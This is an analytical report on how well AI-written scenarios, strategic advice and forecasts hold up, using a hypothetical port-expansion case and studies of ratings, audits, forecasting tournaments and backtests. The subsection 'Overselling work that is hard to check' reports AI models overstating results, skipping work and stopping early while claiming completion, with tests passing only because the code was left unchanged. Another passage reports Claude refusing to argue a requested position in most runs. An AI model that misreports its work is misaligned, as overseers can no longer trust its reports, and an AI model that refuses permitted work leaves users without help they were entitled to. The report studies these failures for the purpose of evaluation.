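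The Nvidia forecast is the most similar to the port scenario, since professionals predicted something that hadn't happened yet. It is still a poor match, because it looked one month ahead and step (d) is ten years away. Traders have also usually built public information about Nvidia into its share price already, so knowing that information adds little to a forecast. No market does the same for knowledge about ports, so an AI that has read widely about canal closures and port competition might add more to a ten-year scenario than to a one-month share forecast.

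In none of these studies did participants judge a chain of events. In most of them, a misled reader got one answer wrong. But an official who is misled a little about each of the four steps in the port scenario can estimate the probability of the whole scenario at nearly double the correct value.

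## Ratings and audits of AI-written scenarios and strategic advice

Nobody can yet compare an AI-written ten-year scenario with the ten years it describes. Researchers have therefore asked readers to rate such texts, or looked for patterns that good advice shouldn't show, such as the same recommendation for every client.

### High marks for plausibility

The largest set of ratings comes from *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong if AI agents took over or assisted with 2,078 work tasks. Workers rated a sample of the scenarios about their own jobs from 1 to 5, and an LLM judge rated all the scenarios on the same scale.

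| Average rating | Workers | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The workers knew the jobs, so their ratings deserve more weight than a stranger's, but they saw only 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the total. The judge rated every scenario but hardly distinguished between them. Its average score was 4.81 on a whole-number scale with a maximum of 5, so at least 81% of the scenarios got the top mark. If the ministry used an equally lenient judge to pick the best of a hundred port drafts, 81 or more would tie for first.

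Readers were about as satisfied with an older model. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write 117 stories about harm from AI in the American news media of 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the European Union's transparency rules for AI-generated content were in force. The study had 234 raters, six for each pair of stories. The original stories averaged 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. The rewritten ones scored 0.38 points lower for severity but practically the same for plausibility.

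So readers found a future with the rules about as believable as one without them, which is what a scenario planner would want. But their ratings can't show whether the rules would work, because GPT-4 wrote the rules' effects into each story. In one original, a fabricated scandal drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, readers in the story notice the "AI-generated" label and pay attention to the fact-checkers. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the stories mostly assume effective enforcement. If the port official asked for a new draft in which the ministry cuts its fees, the AI would probably write an equally plausible story in which the shipping lines stay, even if lower fees wouldn't keep them in reality.

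### Plausible but familiar

The workplace scenarios scored much higher for plausibility than for novelty. The researchers attribute this to workers recognising real risks from their jobs and the judge matching the scenarios to patterns in its training text. On this view, high plausibility with low novelty is harmless, because common risks are both believable and unoriginal. A list of them is a reasonable start for a ministry that has never considered its port's weaknesses.

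But the same ratings could mean that the model repeats whatever people write about most, and that readers find it plausible because they have read it before. A high score would then show how often a risk appears in print, which depends on what journalists and consultants find interesting as well as on what happens. The average ratings fit both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would have to find out how often the highly rated risks occurred. The low marks for novelty also came mostly from the judge, which has processed far more text than any worker could read and so will rate fewer things as rare. The workers' novelty ratings were close to the middle of the scale.

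Ratings also don't cover the scenarios that the model never wrote. The researchers sorted the 8,356 generated scenarios and 233 real cases into 15 categories, and only real cases fell under geopolitical and security risks. This is partly because the prompt asked about single work tasks, few of which involve geopolitics. The same gap would be serious in a set of scenarios for a port that depends on a canal.

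Barnett and colleagues saw a similar narrowing with much broader prompts. When they asked GPT-4 ten times for a story about AI news and people's well-being, nine of the ten stories were about mental harm and none was about physical harm. They got more variety by asking for each of 50 specific harms that earlier researchers had compiled from human-written scenarios, although GPT-4 produced usable stories for only 39. Because a request for ten scenarios may produce ten about the canal, the ministry could ask separately about a recession, a rail link and a dock strike. It would then get at least one scenario about each, though this method only covers causes that somebody has already listed.

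### Panels of simulated experts

A ministry short of time could also use AI to simulate the experts. Ross and Ross (2026) tried this for Germany's energy transition up to 2050 in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. They used a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five experts on subjects such as regulation, infrastructure and public opinion. The simulated experts agreed on 15 uncertain factors with three possible states each, then filled in a cross-impact matrix like the port's, but with 1,890 scores instead of a handful.

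A computer then simulated 10,000 possible pathways from those scores. Next, the model played ten stakeholders, including a trade union and an environmental group, who chose one of four shortlisted pathways. Finally, it played three specialists who turned the chosen pathway into figures such as carbon prices. The simulated experts had instructions to criticise each other and not to agree too quickly. Their discussions run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the argument behind any score.

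Real experts would need a great deal of time to give 1,890 scores, and small projects often can't pay for it. A simulated panel also costs very little to rerun, so a planner can change its members to test how much the preferred pathway depends on them.

The disagreements are less useful than they look, because one model writes all of them. When a real marine insurer gives a different score from a shipping economist, the insurer may know from contracts and past claims how quickly lines come back. The simulated insurer and economist both draw only on what the model has learned. The uncertainty also comes from the model, because the simulated panel attached a confidence level to each score and the computer varied the confident scores less from run to run. If the score for an influence was wrong but had high confidence, nearly the same error appears in all 10,000 pathways. The share of pathways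 that reach net-zero emissions is therefore not the probability that Germany will reach net zero.

Ross and Ross present their work as a proof of concept and did not compare the panel's scores with those of real experts. They warn that combinations that pass the consistency test can still make an incoherent story. They also told the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero, so the panel's choice of one is not evidence that the goal is realistic.

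### The same advice for every company

Advice can be plausible without having much to do with the client. In an audit published in March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked language models to choose between two ways of resolving a tension in a company's strategy, such as automating jobs or using technology to support the people who do them. The audit covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Levina writes in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies, regardless of context. Their choices should have varied if they were responding to each company's situation.

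Rogelberg reports that rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The researchers think the models have absorbed the good or bad reputation of certain words, so that "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated regardless of what the company sells.

Uniform advice can still be good advice. If supporting workers is the better choice for 70% of companies, a model that recommends it every time will be right 70% of the time, which may be better than many consultants manage. But its recommendation doesn't help a company find out whether it belongs to the other 30%. The audit had no results from real companies, so it can't show how often the fashionable choice would have been wrong.

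*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication, disputes the claim about context. It covers 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four strategic choices. Both models leaned towards the buzzwords when the question was generic, but both were also highly sensitive to specific information about the organisation. With that information, GPT-4o's recommendation reversed completely, and the share of its answers classed as direct rose from 72% to 98%. When told to argue for the less fashionable side, Claude refused or failed in 75% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.5%.

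The pilot covered two models, with only ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt, so it can't overturn a much larger audit. It does suggest that the result depends on what kind of detail the user supplies. A complete reversal isn't clearly a good sign, because neither study could show which recommendation was right for the organisation described.

A ministry can check its own case for this problem. Building the port in two phases had the smallest regret in the earlier comparison, but "phased" and "flexible" are also fashionable words, and an AI might recommend a phased plan for any port. The official could submit the brief once as written and once with the added fact that a half-dredged channel is of little use. If the AI still recommends building in phases, its advice probably wasn't based on the facts about the port.

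### Probabilities that depend on the question

Asking for numbers instead of recommendations brings a different inconsistency. For *OptimismBench* (2026), Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The 60 scenarios concerned everyday matters such as exams, projects and businesses. The two answers should add up to 100, and the benchmark's score is the amount by which they miss:

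score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Fourteen models scored above zero, by 4.2 to 16.6 points on average, and only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below it. Cho and Koshiyama call the fourteen optimistic and the two pessimistic, but their formula doesn't support those labels, because swapping a model's answers for success and failure leaves its score unchanged. A model that gives success 70 and failure 30 when the true chances are even is too optimistic, yet it scores zero. The result is better described as a tendency of most models to overestimate the chance of whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama come close to saying this when they note that GPT-5.4 mini inflated good and bad outcomes alike.

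This tendency could matter more to the ministry than optimism. GPT-5.4 had an average score of 10. Suppose it gives a 28% chance that the port loses half its traffic and, in a separate conversation, an 82% chance that it doesn't, which implies an 18% chance of the loss. The full expansion breaks even at 25%, so an official would cancel it after asking the first question but build it after asking the second.

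Adding a single sentence to the text also moved the estimates. A favourable one, such as a note that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, raised them by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The sentences contained real information, so some movement is reasonable, but a total difference of 20 to 26 points is a lot for one fact. It suggests that a vivid detail in the port draft could sway an AI forecaster as well as the official. A warning about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points.

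The models committed the conjunction fallacy much less often than the people Tversky and Kahneman tested. Five models committed it in at most 10% of cases, perhaps because they had learned from the many texts that discuss it. They were worse at updating. When the evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, their probabilities moved the wrong way in 27 to 47% of cases. A scenario whose steps build on each other requires this kind of updating.

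A model's advice can also diverge from its estimates. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it recommended acting and how strongly it recommended not acting. For six of the seven, the two ratings added up to 13 to 69 points less than 100. An adviser may reasonably recommend both options weakly, so this is not an error in the same sense. But it means that the ministry can't work out a model's probability for step (d) from how strongly it recommends the expansion.

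### Overselling work that is hard to check

All of these studies examine a finished answer and assume that the AI did the work behind it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions that assumption in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay based mainly on working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their results, failed to mention problems and stopped early while reporting that they had finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't check. They seemed to "barely try at all" on conceptual and written work, which is the hardest kind to check.

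In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described the result in its report as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't. A port draft could similarly come with a long list of completed research steps but not mention that the AI never looked up whether shipping lines returned after earlier disruptions.

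Having a second AI review the work helped in simpler cases, but the reviewer sometimes believed that unfinished work was complete because of the first AI's write-up. Runs in which the AI cheated could get better reviews than honest runs while achieving less. Reviewers caught more cheating when Greenblatt told them which kind to look for. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for work that looked good to its graders, much as the theory of undetected errors would predict.

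This is one researcher's experience, without a systematic count or a comparison group. Greenblatt gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them run unsupervised for a long time, and acknowledges that both make such failures more common. It was also often unclear whether a model had misrepresented its work or just wasn't capable enough. The most detailed examples come from programming, where Greenblatt could eventually find out what had happened. The claim about conceptual writing is closest to the ministry's case but has the fewest examples, partly because carelessness is hard to prove in an essay nobody can check.

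Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt expected a modest improvement at most on this kind of work, because Anthropic had also described the two earlier models favourably and its tests probably cover long, difficult tasks less well. However, for tasks as hard to check as those in the essay, Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on questions where experts themselves often disagree.

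Newer models have replaced both of the ones Greenblatt used, so the ministry's own AI may behave differently. Greenblatt's models typically acknowledged that they had skipped something as soon as they were asked directly, so as a quick precaution, an official could ask the AI which claims in the draft it had looked up and which it had not.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking several models and trusting whatever they agree on may not help the ministry avoid these problems. Two LLM judges in the workplace study agreed 98.9% of the time, but almost every scenario got a high mark. Two judges who each called a random 99% of the scenarios plausible would agree 98% of the time.

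Even when models do more than give high marks, they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges choose the better of two answers where the correct choice was known. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula used earlier for port drafts makes the three together worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5.

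Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time about whether shipping lines return when premiums fall. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 93% of the time. If all three instead shared one judgment in 56% of cases, which gives the correlation Hossain and colleagues found, a unanimous answer would be right 75% of the time, barely better than asking one model.

Legal questions show how this affects a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. The ministry is in a worse position than a lawyer, because it has no answer key for year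 ten and can't tell which model is best.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which would favour mixing developers. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). Both studies found that more accurate models have more errors in common. The correlation between leading and small open models was only 0.07, so adding the small ones gave more independent evidence.

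The accuracy of the voting models matters as well as their independence. On the main set of questions, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. On a second set, about the safety of answers, the three averaged 71% individually and their vote was right 68% of the time. Voting works best where the models are already reliable, and nobody has shown that they are reliable on questions about shipping lines ten years from now.

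Disagreement may be more useful to the official than agreement. If models with so much in common give probabilities of 20% and 60% for the same step, that step is worth raising with a broker or a shipping economist. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on any vote. For the port, those examples would have to be past disruptions with known outcomes.

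## Tests of AI foresight against what later happened

A few research groups have asked AI systems to predict events and then checked the predictions against what happened. Nearly all of their questions were settled within weeks or months, so they are closer to step (a) of the port scenario, in which premiums double within two years, than to step (d).

### Thirty ventures and the money they raised

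Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people predict which projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The 30 projects were American technology projects that launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money in autumn 2025. Both groups judged the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. The researchers posted the predictions online before the results came in.

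Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and a project's rank depended on how many it won. The same comparisons were also split among 346 managers, who made three each. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
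|---|---|---|
| Best model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini was the best of 19 models on one small sample, so its correlation of 0.74 probably overstates its ability, just as the best-looking of ten port drafts tends to look better than it is. Its lead over the best investor also narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). But the 19 models averaged 0.51, higher than any human result, and that average isn't inflated by selecting the best model. When the researchers ran the models on a second sample of 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower. The models' standings in the two samples correlated at 0.54, so a ministry that chose its AI by one such test would be relying partly on luck.

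The managers did much better on a measure closer to an investor's interests. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so results on this measure depended almost entirely on spotting a few big successes. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the five projects that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. Similarly, a ministry can misjudge many small risks without serious harm if it recognises the one that would halve the port's traffic.

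Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn that a human check on a stronger forecaster can make its predictions worse, though they limit this warning to well-defined tasks with standard information. They also note that their test didn't cover long horizons or competitors who react to each other. The port scenario has both a long horizon and a rival port whose owners will watch what the ministry builds.

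The models in this test gave their answers directly to the researchers. In the Nvidia experiment, executives used ChatGPT's advice to make their own forecasts, and they did worse. A ministry may therefore get better forecasts by collecting a model's probabilities than by discussing the question with it.

### AI level with professional forecasters

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Forecasting tournaments make such disagreements useful by scoring everyone on the same questions.

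Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots (AI forecasting programs). The bots finished 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They were 1.25 points behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 points behind that summer, and the summer gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

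In the summer results, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The quality of the bots varied widely, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. The tie therefore applies to selected, specialised bots, and a ministry that uses an ordinary chatbot can't assume it forecasts as well.

AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot came third in the spring 2026 cup and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup by late August. De Neufville works with the company behind the spring bot, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the cup. AFP reported the result in October in a story on forecasting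 start-ups.

Results from a separate benchmark support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander treats the question of whether AI can make ordinary forecasts well as largely settled. He puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised systems, and argues that researchers now need to learn how AI performance declines on less conventional questions. His first example is the conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. Every step of the port scenario after the first needs such a forecast.

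### Replaying the news

Tournaments are slow because each new model must be tested on events that haven't happened yet. Researchers can avoid the wait by replaying past news to a model whose training ended before the events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) did this for late December 2025 to late March 2026. On each simulated day, AI agents could search millions of articles published up to that date and revise their answers to 330 questions about world events.

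The questions offered no options to choose from. An agent had to think of up to five possible answers and give each a probability. Its score on a question was

1 − the sum of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others, and the sum includes the true answer even if the agent never thought of it. Suppose an agent gives one candidate for prime minister a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. It scores 0.75 if the first candidate gets the job and 0.15 if the second does. If the job goes to someone the agent didn't name, it scores −0.45, which is worse than the 0 it would get for not answering.

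The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first on 25% of the questions. The leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored below zero in their standard setups. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 0.5.

These results look much worse than a tie with professionals, but the tasks differ. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives the right answer half the time, while open questions have no such baseline. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and no professionals answered the full set of questions for comparison. On events that a betting market also covered, GPT-5.5 sometimes did better than the market, as with the Super Bowl, and sometimes clearly worse, as with the Grammy awards. Still, writing a scenario is more like answering an open question, because someone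 has to think of a rival port before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues started every agent with the weakest agent's forecasts. None had recovered to a score of zero by the end of the three months, even though they received feedback that their forecasts were losing points. If agents stick to poor starting points like this, the ministry should occasionally ask for a new scenario instead of having the AI update last year's.

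Models also did worse than a betting market in a second replay, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 230 events from the betting site Polymarket. Every model was less accurate than the market's prices at the time. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, summed over all possible answers, compared with 0.498 for the market. Ye and colleagues had kept only events with plenty of trading, so the market prices were well informed. The ministry has no market to consult about its port, which leaves more room for an AI to be useful but no benchmark to check it against.

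### How known outcomes spoil a backtest

A backtest gives a method only past information and scores it on what followed. The ministry could try one by asking today's AI to write a scenario for the Suez Canal as if it were January 2021. But the model's training data covers the container ship that later ran aground there and the attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, and an instruction to ignore these events doesn't remove what the model learned about them. A draft that included both would therefore not be good evidence of foresight.

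Even partial knowledge of the outcomes can inflate a model's backtest score. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of 30% of the test questions and gets 60% of the others right. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, in the backtest, but only 60% on questions about the future.

Even when a model is tested on events from after its training, it may still find the answer if it can search the web. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, explain that publishers update articles without changing the original date, and that later events can affect how search engines rank old pages. A search limited to January can still turn up hints of what happened in March. The researchers used fixed monthly copies of news articles instead of live web search, and *FutureSim* also blocks its agents' access to the web.

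Test questions can give away their answers. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news reports, and found that some still hinted at the answer after filtering. When they trained a forecasting model without removing the hints, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

The choice of question also carries information about what happened, and this is harder to remove. Someone who writes a test about 2021 today will ask about the Suez Canal because it was blocked that year, whereas a planner at the time had to decide which of the world's shipping routes to worry about. In *FutureSim*, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by predicting that nobody new would be appointed to a post. The questions came from reports of things that had happened, so "nothing changes" was rarely the right answer, though it often is for a port authority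 in an ordinary year.

All these precautions limit a clean test to the period since the model's training ended, which is usually only months long. A clean ten-year backtest would need a model trained only on text from before late 2016, and the ministry would learn little from such a model about the one it uses.

### Futures generated from 2021 data

Polyscene, the scenario software described earlier, isn't a language model and has no memory of the news, so Abdelwahed and colleagues could start it from data for 1 January 2021 without this kind of leak. In one case study, they entered the relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States and asked which wars could follow within five events.

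The software produced eight futures, and five of the 15 possible pairs of countries go to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had fought by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought.

A random pick of five of the 15 pairs would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because nobody in 2021 thought that Israel was as likely to fight the United States as to fight Iran. The seven pairs that the software's own starting data classed as hostile or tense give a fairer comparison.

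| Rule for naming possible wars | Pairs named | Actual wars included | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name every pair | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Name the pairs that were hostile or tense in January 2021 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Use Polyscene | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Polyscene improved on the simple rule by leaving out two pairs that stayed at peace: Russia and Israel, and China and the United States. Dropping two of the seven pairs at random would have had a 29% chance of keeping all three wars. The software may have some skill, but this result can't distinguish it from moderate luck. An even better baseline would be a list that an ordinary analyst wrote in January 2021, when Russian-backed forces had already been fighting in eastern Ukraine for years.

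Hindsight can also enter through the study's design, because the researchers chose the six countries, the rules and the limit of five events after the wars had happened. They took some precautions, such as setting the hostility thresholds from 2020 data, and they present the comparison with history as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

A scenario can also predict the right outcome but get the events that lead to it wrong. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support and threatens Russia. In reality, Iran supplied drones to Russia. The Suez set had a similar problem. In it, container lines divert because of a blockage that the authorities later clear, whereas in late 2023 they diverted because of attacks on ships. For the port ministry, this difference matters more than the correctly predicted diversion, because step (b) depends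 on the lines staying away. Lines come back soon after a canal reopens, but attacks can keep them away for years.

The Suez set also missed a disruption. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars and other manufacturers paused production in Europe because diverted ships had delayed their parts, but none of the generated futures includes a factory stoppage. Under the software's rules, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Those six events exceed the limit of five, so no search within that limit could have found a stoppage.

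Raising the limit would allow such futures, but would also add others that never happen. The conflict set grows from eight futures with five events to 11 with seven. A larger limit adds futures without removing any, so coverage cannot fall, and judging a planner on coverage alone rewards producing as many futures as possible. The ministry could get perfect coverage with three scenarios: the port loses less than a tenth of its traffic, between a tenth and a half, or more than half. One of them is certain to come true, but together they don't help the ministry decide whether to build.

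A fair test would count false alarms as well as hits and compare both counts with those of a simple rule fixed in advance. Attaching a probability to each future would be better still, because a forecaster who spreads probability over many futures can assign less to the one that happens.

### How the authors of "AI 2027" graded it

A single detailed scenario is easier to prove wrong than a broad set. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, describes the development of advanced AI in dated steps. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three.

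This is more informative than a verdict of right or wrong, and it was possible only because the scenario contained dates and quantities. A similar grade for the port draft might find that premiums had risen by 60% in two years instead of doubling. But the *AI 2027* grade is a self-assessment, and descriptive predictions leave room for generous judgments. It also covers only the first months of the scenario. The most dramatic later events depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and getting the early months roughly right is weak evidence for that. Similarly, a correct forecast about premiums would support the port draft without showing that the ministry will lose half its traffic. When the ministry splits the scenario into separate questions, it would learn more by including early ones that test the later links.

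### From months to ten years

Tests over decades are rare, and the best-known one concerns human experts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. They gave probabilities for which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

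So expert knowledge can improve forecasts over such long periods, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance. Forecasts of rare changes can also score well without special insight. If 3% of the events in question happen, someone who answers 0.03 every time gets an average Brier score of 0.029, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. An adviser with a low score on such questions may know only that the events are rare.

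Present conditions predict further ahead for some subjects than for others. Suppose a port's traffic, measured as its deviation from trend, has a correlation of 0.8 with the same figure a year later. If each year's figure depends only on the one before and on new shocks, the correlation over ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Today's figure then explains 64% of the variation one year ahead but only about 1% ten years ahead. For something that changes as slowly as national borders, the yearly correlation might be 0.98. The ten-year correlation would then be 0.82, and the present would still explain two-thirds of the variation.

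The port scenario contains both kinds of event. Because a harbour takes years to design, finance and build, much of the evidence for the rival port in step (c) may already exist. Insurance premiums, by contrast, can double in a week. A forecaster might therefore do better on step (c), six years ahead, than on whether premiums will still be high in year three.

Much of the forecasting skill that AI has shown so far depends on recent news. When Goel and colleagues stopped the daily supply of articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. When they asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due, it reached 31.2%. Ye and colleagues found that models with search tools improved from an average Brier score of 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while models without them didn't improve. A ten-year forecast is made before nearly all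 the news that will matter. The ministry can use some of that news if it asks again each year and builds in phases, but not if it has to commit to the whole expansion now.

Models also have less material for learning to forecast ten years ahead, because fewer questions with that horizon have known answers. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on about 52,000 short-range questions from past news, and it then forecast about as well as much larger commercial models. Training on events a few months away may teach habits that also help over ten years, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. It may also teach a model to predict that little will change, which works well over three months but poorly for step (d).

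These reasons justify doubt but don't show that AI fails at long range. Human professionals face the same lack of news and practice, and an AI that has read about hundreds of ports might lose less of its skill than they do when forecasting ten years ahead. But even a tie with them would not answer the ministry's question. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. Equal rank means just as little on a hard enough question, because an AI could match the best professionals on step (d) while both did no better than an official who looked up how often ports have lost half their traffic within a decade.

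## Scoring the reasoning instead of the conclusion

Nobody can grade step (d) of the port scenario until year ten, but an official can read the argument for it today. Several research groups have therefore proposed grading the argument. The official might check whether the draft covers how often ports have lost half their traffic before, or why the shipping lines might come back. Grading the argument helps only if well-argued forecasts tend to be more accurate. Researchers can test that wherever people have recorded their forecasts and their reasons.

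### Sixty markers and 55,463 forecasts

The largest test of this kind is in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used data from the tournament in which Mellers and colleagues had compared scenario training with probability training. Participants gave probabilities for world events and could add a written rationale for their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 of about 425,000 rationales.

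The researchers described 60 reasoning patterns, which they call explanation quality markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected "statistical reasoning", which includes starting from how often similar events have happened, to go with better forecasts. GPT-4o then read each rationale with its question and forecast, and scored every pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence or 2 for clear evidence. The scoring cost about $400. The researchers dropped ten patterns because they were too rare.

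They combined the other 50 scores into one number with a LASSO regression, which looks for the weights that best predict accuracy and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. To keep the test fair, they divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and scored the fifth, then repeated this for each group. For single forecasts, 19 patterns kept a weight:

quality score = −0.045 + 0.023 × (forecast matches rationale) + 0.011 × (outcome called inevitable or impossible) − 0.019 × (extreme confidence) − 0.010 × (confirmation bias) + 15 smaller terms.

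Each pattern enters the formula as the number of standard deviations it is above or below its average. The measure of accuracy was the recent crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd.

The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season. Older text-analysis methods, such as counting types of words, reached 0.06 and 0.39. The seasonal figure is higher because luck evens out over many questions.

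A ministry with one draft to judge should expect something closer to the lower figure. If the scores and the accuracy both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the higher-scoring of two forecasts is also the more accurate one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. That gives 56% for a correlation of 0.19 and 67% for 0.51.

The figure of 0.19 is modest, but it compares well with the alternatives. When Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next, the quality score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy did (0.16 against 0.13). Past accuracy was much better at predicting which forecasters would do well over a whole season (0.70 against 0.55). But no AI has a track record on ten-year scenarios, and the ministry can score a rationale without one.

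### Which kinds of reasoning went with accuracy

The pattern with the largest positive weight was a match between the forecast and the rationale. The outcome described as most likely in the rationale should have the highest probability, and the doubt expressed there should fit that probability. More accurate forecasters also tended to mention how much time was left before the question closed. Less accurate ones oversimplified, looked only for evidence that supported their view, or analysed the case without considering what had happened in similar cases.

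Karvetski and colleagues expected "scenario reasoning", the structured exploration of more than one plausible future, to go with better forecasts. It had no weight in either of their regression models, one for single forecasts and one for forecasters. Causal reasoning, which appeared in 77% of rationales, had a small negative weight in both models, as did speculative words such as "could" and "might". Statistical reasoning appeared in only 19% of rationales and had a very small positive weight. The port draft is a chain of causes with no figures on past ports, so it relies on kinds of reasoning that did not go with better forecasts.

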